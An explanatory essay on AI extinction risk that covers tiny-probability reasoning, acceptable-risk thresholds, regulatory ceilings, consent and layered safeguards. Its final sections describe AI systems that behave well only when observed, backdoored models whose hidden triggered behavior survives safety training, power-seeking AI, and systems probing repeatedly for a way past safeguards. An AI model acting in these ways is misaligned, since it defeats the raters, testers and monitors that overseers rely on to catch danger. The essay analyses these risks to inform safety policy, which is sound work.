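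### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, regardless of what is at stake. Pascal could then refuse a mugger who offers him a tiny chance of an enormous reward in exchange for his wallet. But supporters of the idea disagree about the threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, a risk reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion and thinks the threshold can reasonably differ from person to person.

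The main problem is that anyone can divide a large risk into pieces that fall below the threshold. A 1% chance of extinction over a century is less than one in 3 million per day. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold one day at a time would ignore the risk every day, and therefore the whole 1%. Monton's threshold is much lower, but dividing the century into microseconds would have the same effect. Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that a person who rounds two risks down to zero no longer has a reason to prefer the smaller one.

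The natural solution is to add up the probabilities of similar outcomes before applying the threshold. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a rule that does this for outcomes of similar value, but acknowledges that it fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the one before. These prizes differ too much in value to be grouped, so with a threshold of one in a million, the rule ignores every prize and treats the lottery as worthless, even though a player is certain to win something.

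A decision about extinction is much simpler than that lottery. Extinction would be about as bad on one day as on another, so we can group the possible dates into a single outcome. Even a 0.1% total risk is ten times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three. Nobody can dismiss AI risk at that level just because the probability is small.

### The chance of making a difference

People who work on AI safety often answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the risk from AI is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows why this answer isn't enough. Suppose everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send all of humanity to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley says he can make the coin land on heaven in return for your wallet. He adds that this cannot be a Pascal's mugging, because the chance of hell is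 50%. You should still keep your wallet, because there is almost no chance that giving it to him would change anything.

The relevant quantity is therefore the effect of an action on the risk:

P(catastrophe if you do nothing) − P(catastrophe if you act)

Even when the risk is high, a project may reduce it by only a tiny amount, or may increase it. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a discussion of the same post, one reader pointed out that people in AI safety think some of their colleagues' respected projects increase the danger, although they disagree about which ones.

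Thornley thinks an ordinary person's chance of averting disaster is high enough that the objection doesn't apply, because that person is at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since nearly everyone else is just as close to them, including people who want AI companies to go faster.

The number of people working on the problem gives a better idea of one person's chance of preventing extinction. If 10,000 people could together lower the risk by one percentage point, each would lower it by one in a million on average, which would save 8,000 of the people alive today in expectation. The one percentage point is invented, and any particular person's effect could differ greatly from the average, but one in a million is far higher than the chance that the stranger controls God's coin.

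A government can make a much larger difference to the risk. One reader of Thornley's post noted that the reply "the risk is high" makes more sense in an argument about public policy, where people usually assume that society could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough for the US government or the whole world. Whether a government can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost is an ordinary policy question that does not depend on any theory of tiny probabilities.

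### Seat belts and votes

People routinely wear seat belts and helmets to guard against chances of death of about one in a million, and nobody calls this fanatical. The risk of dying is about one in a million for every 500 miles travelled by car or 35 miles by bicycle. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that effects on the far future matter most when choosing what to do, and they compare efforts to protect that future with wearing a seat belt.

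*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that putting on a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas fanaticism means being willing to sacrifice almost anything. This objection seems right, since the comparison shows that a one-in-a-million chance can justify a small effort, but not that it can justify a whole career. Drivers can also treat wearing a seat belt as a lifelong habit, which protects them against a total risk of about 1 in 100 of dying in a crash.

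Voting is closer to work on AI safety, because many people contribute to one result and most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose one vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off each. A vote for that candidate has an expected value to the country of $3,000. That is worth an hour at the polling station, even though the vote will almost certainly not change the outcome. The chance of making a difference is harder to estimate for a single AI safety project, because nobody has evidence comparable to the polls and past results that give some idea of how close an election will be.

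Kosonen uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth to show what happens if everyone ignores small chances of making a difference. Suppose 100,000 launchers each have a one-in-20,000 chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance of at least one hit is more than 99%. But each launcher's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so operators who applied his rule separately would not fire, and the asteroid would hit the Earth. They could avoid this by considering the launchers' combined chance of success. Kosonen argues that people working to prevent extinction can also consider their combined chance, and that it is too large to ignore.

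A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replied that a driver who skips the seat belt today is likely to skip it again, so her decision affects her total risk. By contrast, the reader said, one person has much less influence over what the rest of humanity does about extinction. This is a fair reason for an individual to be cautious about taking credit for a group's success, but it doesn't help the group if everyone uses it as a reason not to act.

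In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) concludes that it is hard to find a rule that rejects the main projects for protecting the long-term future without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

### When every later century is dangerous

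Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but still thinks Bostrom's conclusion is wrong. He objects that people who believe the risk of extinction is high usually overlook what this implies about later centuries. If those centuries are dangerous too, humanity probably won't last long enough to have an enormous future, even if it survives this century.

Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect the following number of centuries, including this one:

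1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is then worth 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries of human existence. The table shows how the result depends on the risk in later centuries.

| Risk in each later century | Centuries humanity can expect if it survives this one | Value of cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 0.05 centuries |
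| 2% | 50 | 0.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 centuries |

If humanity were certain to last a billion years after surviving this century, the same cut would be worth 100,000 centuries. With a risk of 20% per century, the cut would be worth two million times less, which is still five years of life for everyone on Earth. Thorstad's argument therefore leaves a strong reason to reduce the risk, but not one that outweighs everything else.

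Thorstad also considers the possibility that life will keep improving or the population will grow. Even if a century's value rises with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

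Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes another feature of Bostrom's argument, its use of the total risk over humanity's whole future. A billion years contains 10 million centuries. To have even a millionth of a percent chance of surviving all of them, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. No program that reduces risk only in this century can achieve that.

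### Could the danger be temporary?

The best reply is that the risk may be high now and much lower later. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% from then on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human survival. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably die out before the danger passes. Similarly, a person with a 20% chance of dying each day should do a great deal to survive if the danger lasts for a weekend, but will almost certainly die if it lasts for a year.

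Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and he calculates that even uniting the world under one government would make large countries value safety at most 20 times as much as they do now. He gives more weight to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main worry is new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

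Thorstad leaves out the most relevant version of the reply, that AI itself could end the dangerous period. If people build superintelligence and keep control of it, it might help them prevent engineered pandemics, wars and the release of more dangerous AI systems. Much of the risk might then come from a single transition. This is plausible, but the protection would have to be extremely reliable and last for thousands of years.

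Nobody needs to be confident in this reply for it to make a difference. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this one. If humanity survives this century, the number of centuries she should expect is:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 1,000

Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then be worth about 10 centuries, or 200 times as much as if she were sure the danger would continue. A 10% chance is not tiny, so she can reason this way without being a fanatic. But someone who gives the safe future only a one-in-a-billion chance, and offsets those odds by assuming that future would contain 10⁵² lives, faces the problem of Pascal's mugging again.

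### Which arguments need tiny probabilities?

A government can justify many precautions without relying on tiny probabilities or future generations. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper discusses spending $1 billion on AI safety for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If that catastrophe would kill everyone alive today, the money would save about 3,400 Americans in expectation, at around $290,000 each. US agencies regularly pay far more to save a life. Ordinary safety rules involve similarly small chances, and many programs of this size could together reduce the risk by much more.

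How much a donor values future generations can change the decision. The same $1 billion would save 80,000 people worldwide in expectation, or one per $12,500, while *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000. On these figures, a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy bed nets. Giving future generations even a modest weight could reverse that. But a single $4,000 donation to AI safety would have only about a one-in-25-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, so the donor must also be willing to count it as part of a larger effort.

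Only the most extreme claims depend entirely on tiny probabilities. If the future could contain 10²⁴ people, expected-value reasoning would favor spending $4,000 on AI safety over saving a life with bed nets, even if the money lowered the risk of extinction by barely more than one in 10²⁴. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* rejects this reasoning for much larger reductions in risk too, preferring bed nets to funding a researcher whose work might reduce the risk by one in 10²⁰.

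## How low should the risk be before developers go ahead?

Nobody has settled how much risk of extinction a developer may take. The acceptable risk is not obviously zero, because advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and anyone who dies while developers wait would miss those benefits. Economists and philosophers who have tried to calculate the highest acceptable risk have reached figures from about 0.001% to 97%. The figures vary mainly with how much each author thinks people would gain from AI, and with whether the alternative is to wait or to give AI up forever.

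### Growth against a one-time risk

Before Jones modeled spending on safety, he modeled the decision to develop AI at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance, δ, of killing everyone. Going ahead is worthwhile if:

(1 − δ) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without AI

The highest tolerable risk is 50% if AI would make the future twice as valuable, and just under 5% if AI would make it 5% more valuable.

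The increase in the future's value depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, known as logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. At 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before. The table gives the highest risk that Jones found worth taking.

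| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In slides from 2025, Jones summarized the results for 10% growth as 2% or less at a risk aversion of 2 or 3, but that is correct only at 3.

The large drop between the first two rows comes from a ceiling on satisfaction. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which matches the value of a statistical life in the United States. Satisfaction per year is then:

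| Consumption compared with today | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 7 | 6.5 |

At a risk aversion of 2, no amount of wealth can raise satisfaction above 7. Someone who stakes a life worth 6 to get one worth 7 should accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of losing. Jones's figure of 7.1% is half that because ordinary growth would bring much of the same gain without AI, only later.

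The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones assumes that people normally have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1%, so each year counts 2% less than the one before. If AI halves the death rate, each year counts only 1.5% less, and the rest of a person's life is worth a third more (2 ÷ 1.5). A 25% risk of extinction cancels that gain, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Jones argues that a death from cancer and a death from AI are equivalent, so a planner can trade one risk directly against the other.

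These figures are probably too high to use as limits in a real decision. Jones's planner must choose between developing AI now and never developing it, even though waiting might make it safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for pauses, and some of them were worthwhile when the model was run with corrected code. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity, and he acknowledges that many people would disagree.

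### When should nobody build it?

Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter limits. They calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept to build AI that would take over the economy and make it grow by 30% a year. If the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, the limit is 45% at a risk aversion of 1, but only 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. (Their text mistakenly gives the middle figure as 0.0028%.) Under the assumptions they consider realistic, a planner should not build such an AI unless the risk can be brought very close to zero.

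They also consider an AI that would bring rapid growth and later, with certainty, kill everyone. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner should build it only if extinction would be at least 196 years away. A planner who does not discount the future should never build it, because no amount of growth makes up for losing a future that could have gone on forever.

The 0.001% limit is much too strict. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results require people today to consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones puts it at six years, based on what people pay for safety. His limits of roughly 2% to 5% are more believable for an AI that brings only growth.

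### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets the highest figures by counting years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at a 20-year-old's death rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when:

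(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. The more realistic alternative is to wait while researchers make the system safer, and Bostrom's next model covers that choice. Each year of waiting costs the lives of people who die before the launch, but it also lowers the risk for everyone else. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

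(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, m₁ is the rate with it, and r is how fast safety work lowers the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, developers should launch once the risk falls to 19%.

Bostrom's value for m₀ is too high for judging delays of a few years. He uses 2.5%, or 1/40, as if people were equally likely to die at every age. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The last column of the table uses this rate instead.

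| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Launch when the risk falls to (Bostrom's death rate) | Launch when the risk falls to (actual death rate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 25% | 8% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

So even with the lower death rate, someone who puts the risk at 1% should wait only if another year of work would remove about half of it. This is the strongest argument against delay for people who think the risk is small. It assumes that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths from disease and old age as soon as it arrives. If new treatments took ten years to reach most people, or saved far fewer of them, a year of waiting would lead to fewer deaths and the acceptable risk would be lower.

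In later models, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Safety tests during the pause would show whether to shorten or extend it. If doctors found a way to slow aging without superintelligence, a delay of 50 years might be best. Bostrom says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

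### Does it matter that Bostrom counts only the living?

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, although his earlier work made them the main reason to prevent extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this, arguing that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first and that policymakers may take the calculation literally.

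Leaving out future generations greatly changes how much risk seems tolerable. In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls to zero as the planner comes to value the future as much as the present. But future generations can also lose from delay, because a nuclear war or a pandemic might end humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021) included such dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

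Jones even finds that a planner who cares a lot about the future should accept a risk above 90% if AI would halve death rates, because every later generation would live longer too. But this result assumes that nobody would ever find another way to lower death rates. That assumption is very unlikely to hold over thousands of years, so the result is a poor reason to take the risk now.

Häggström's other objection is that people care about more than the expected length of their own lives. He thinks the average person would find it crazy to be offered the prospect of living to 1,000 at a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey, and people already accept risky surgery for much smaller gains. But almost everyone would reject one consequence of Bostrom's formula, which gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to killing 97% of people for certain so that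 the other 3% can live for 1,400 years.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in other industries set limits on the probability of an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight-hour, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If airlines together flew 50 million hours a year, a type of failure exactly at that limit would happen once every 20 years on average.

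For nuclear reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per year of serious damage to the core. A hundred reactors that only just met it would average one such accident per century. The benchmark is looser than the aviation limit partly because a damaged core does not usually kill members of the public. Each reactor has a containment building around it, and the one at Three Mile Island held back most of the radioactive material after the partial meltdown there in 1979.

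Neither limit can be applied directly to AI. Aviation and nuclear regulators can test parts, study past accidents and calculate how often several parts will fail together. The accidents they try to prevent are also ones that a country can survive and learn from. An acceptable chance of extinction should be far lower than an acceptable chance of a plane crash, unless the benefits are also far greater.

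### A ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could limit the existential risk each frontier developer may create, for example to 1% per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from the company's work over a coming period, and the company would have to stay below the limit.

To get this number, the group starts with the period in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40% without letting China take the lead. It then divides that risk among three companies, which gives each an average of roughly 1% a month.

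A monthly risk adds up quickly. The chance of getting through a year at 1% a month is 0.99 multiplied by itself 12 times:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

| Time at the ceiling | Risk from one company | Risk from three companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1% | 3% |
| 1 year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The last row shows a weakness of any monthly ceiling. A slower company might comply every month and still impose more total risk, because it spends more months at the limit. To keep the total risk from three companies below 2% over 18 months, each would have to stay below about one in 2,700 per month.

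The AI Futures Project calls its own 1% ceiling "enormously high" and compares it with aviation. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the limit for an aircraft failure, and an AI takeover would permanently disempower humanity and might cause its extinction. The group chose 1% because it thinks a stricter limit might let China take the lead, and because even 1% may be very hard to achieve when AI is improving so fast. The figure is therefore an estimate of what the United States could manage in a race, and it does not justify accepting a 40% chance of takeover.

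In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tested whether a company could keep risk below a ceiling near 1% while finishing at most a year late. In his scenario, the most capable model would pose 57 times the risk the ceiling allows without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve the monthly hazard almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, but it also needs computing power to develop the model. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

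Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from measurements. One of his plans, which puts safety research first, still leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. That is much lower than 75% but higher than Jones's limits for an AI that brings only growth.

### Cost-benefit, a fixed limit or precaution?

A government could choose its limit by weighing costs against benefits, by setting a fixed number, or by requiring proof of safety first.

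Cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of counting the people who would die during a delay. If AI would end all deaths at once, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save more people than would die because of it. On the earlier assumption that AI would save 5 million lives a year, about 0.06 points would be enough. The required reduction therefore varies by a factor of 12 depending on an assumption about medicine that nobody can check in advance, and developers have an obvious interest in the more optimistic assumption.

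With a fixed limit, regulators would not have to settle that argument for every new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying that figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity would have a less than 50% chance of surviving 35 releases. A fixed limit therefore has to cover all releases from all companies together, and someone has to decide how to divide it among them.

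The strictest form of precaution would forbid any action that might cause extinction. Nobody could follow this rule, because even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global disaster. Häggström gives the example of the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. He prefers a more practical form of precaution, in which developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system.

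That version puts the work on the people who know most about the system and who profit from it. But nobody can yet put an upper limit on the risk from superintelligence, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban until someone can, and supporters of the rule should say so. The requirement is more reasonable for weaker systems, because testers can often show that a model lacks the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe.

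The best rule would probably combine a low limit on total risk with a duty on developers to show that they are within it. Being under the limit should not be enough by itself, and cost-benefit analysis would still be useful for deciding how much longer to wait. If another month of testing would cut a 0.5% risk to 0.3%, it would save 16 million lives in expectation, more than the roughly 5 million people who die in a month from all causes.

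### Who can consent to a risk for everyone?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. The driver at least gives them that choice, while AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

The same problem weakens Bostrom's comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation. If a company launches superintelligence, it decides for healthy children as well as for dying people.

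Medical ethics requires each patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this rule cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, because a single refusal could stop any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that developers should have at least the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

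A majority vote would still expose the minority to a risk it had rejected, and future generations could not take part. Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if AI had produced a cure sooner. Many people think exposing someone to a new danger needs a stronger justification than failing to rescue them from an existing one. On that view, developers need consent more than those who ask them to wait do. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved would not make this distinction.

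Consent matters more here than in most engineering decisions, because people who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about whether to take it. Old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy people, and poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people. In Jones's model, someone with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 35% chance of extinction for faster growth, while someone with a risk aversion of 3 would refuse anything above 1.9%. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs are unusually willing to take risks. Growiec and Prettner have the same concern that political leaders and the heads of AI companies might take a gamble most people would refuse.

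### What developers have committed to

The leading companies have written safety frameworks that restrict what they may do with dangerous models, but they have mostly based these limits on capability rather than a maximum probability of disaster. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023. OpenAI tested each model in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. It rated each area low, medium, high or critical, and the highest rating determined whether it could release the model. Anthropic and Google adopted similar frameworks.

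Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, agree to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they go ahead. They define their own criteria, and the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

Testers can check a capability threshold more easily than a probability, which is a good reason to use thresholds. But the public cannot learn from a threshold how much risk a company is willing to take. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report stated that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. Readers could not tell from this whether OpenAI would have released the model with a 1% chance that this assessment was wrong, or with a 10% chance.

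## How can careful development lower the risk?

An AI catastrophe would require several things to go wrong, and developers can make some of them less likely. How much this lowers the overall risk depends on whether methods that work on today's systems also work on far more capable ones. In one economic model, doing safety research early cuts a 10% risk to about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares think no method developers now have would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

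Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend on the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small" but gives no figure. He earlier estimated a 25% chance that things go really badly, so either he doubts that everyone will make the right choices or he has since changed his mind. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His confidence is weak evidence on its own because he runs the company.

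### What careful developers do

Careful developers take precautions at every stage of a model's life:

- They train it to behave well, most often by having people rate its answers. As Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out, this assumes that the raters can recognize good answers.
- They inspect its inner workings. Researchers can give a model examples of honesty, for instance, find the internal activity that goes with them, and then strengthen or weaken it.
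- They test it before anyone uses it, including their own staff. A company may use a new model for its own research before the public gets it, so a test just before release can come too late.
- They secure it, because a thief who copied the model could remove its safeguards.
- They release it in stages, starting with a few users and limited access to other computer systems, and withdraw it if something goes wrong.
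- They hold it back if they find a problem they cannot fix.

Some of these precautions also protect against misuse. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon has to get a model to help, make the weapon, and overcome the defenses against it. Safeguards and security make it harder to get the model's help, while vaccines and disease monitoring limit the damage if an attack happens.

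### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six steps to an existential catastrophe by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen. The last column lists precautions that could lower each probability and so help prevent a loss of control.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability | What could lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
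| People can build affordable AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | Slower development |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Narrower systems that do the same jobs |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use | 40% | Better training and inspection |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Testing, staged release, holding models back |
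| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Monitoring, security, a fast response |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very little |

The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

This matches Carlsmith's published figure of about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six probabilities, so the table is now mainly useful as an illustration.

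If testing and staged release halved the probability of the fourth step, the total risk would also halve, to 2.6%. Halving the probability of the fifth step as well would lower it to 1.3%.

Real precautions may not combine this well. Better training would probably remove the most obvious faults first, leaving those that are harder for testers to find. A test that catches half of all dangerous models today might then catch only a quarter.

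The fourth step can also happen at any company. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a system that causes this much damage. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one company becomes perfectly safe and the others change nothing, the chance falls only to 34%. If all five halve their risk, it falls to 23%.

Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which other companies copy the practices of a careful one. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he accepts that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. If competition makes other developers hurry, their haste could cancel out the benefit of one company's care.

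### Does multiplying steps understate the risk?

Nate Soares (2021) thinks Carlsmith's method produces answers that are much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around 50%. Whatever the subject, six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%.

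The mistake comes from treating related steps as if they were separate. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers each step on its own would put it at 50% and get 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

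If the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, which raises the chance of the second step to 82%. If both happen, the chance of the third is 89%.

Carlsmith was aware of this danger and also tried a version with only three steps. He gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Soares's estimates for the same three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and his quick estimates for all six came to 69%. Each man gets roughly the same answer either way, which suggests that they disagree mainly because of their views about AI, not the number of steps.

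Soares also shows how the method can make survival look unlikely. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). The chance of survival is then only 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. Likewise, a catastrophe could happen without all six of his steps, so he calls his 5% estimate a lower bound. When he tried low and high values for each step, his estimate of the overall risk ranged from about 1% to 40%.

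### Several safeguards at once

Since no single precaution is completely reliable, developers use several at once, which engineers call defense in depth. Engineers often picture each precaution as a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up.

If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand:

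0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together only once in ten billion times, but if they always fail in the same situations, they fail together one time in ten, and having ten is no safer than having one.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Each safeguard in the table below still fails 10% of the time, but in the last column a shared weakness defeats all of them at once 2% of the time.

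| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are unrelated | All fail, with a 2% shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

Once there are three safeguards, adding more of the same kind hardly helps. The developer has to find and fix the shared weakness.

The calculation also covers only one attempt. If each attempt to get past the safeguards has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Carlsmith contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable AI system, or a person misusing one, could keep looking for a way past every safeguard. But each blocked attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the danger and respond.

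### Why AI safeguards may share weaknesses

Many AI safeguards depend on someone noticing bad behavior. If a dangerous system behaves well whenever it might be observed, three of these safeguards will fail for the same reason, since raters will approve of its answers, testers will pass it, and the first users will report no problems.

Using AI to supervise AI can create another shared weakness. Some developers have one model rate another's answers according to written principles. Dung and Mai note that this can work even when both started as the same model, but such models may also share blind spots.

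In an experiment that Dung and Mai cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues studied a model that behaved badly only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good behavior, and training against deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior could all fail to remove the hidden behavior.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. One is that a technique may work only up to a certain level of capability, so it could fail if capability jumps suddenly. Another is expense, because a company losing customers to a faster rival may cut back on training, testing and security all at once. Their analysis is theoretical, so it does not give the probability that any set of safeguards would fail together.

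Whether safeguards fail independently affects which research is worth funding. Suppose a company has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time and can add one of two others. Option A fails 5% of the time, but always in cases where the first safeguard has failed too. Option B fails 20% of the time, independently of the first. Both safeguards would fail together 5% of the time with A but only 2% of the time with B, so B gives better protection even though it is less reliable on its own.

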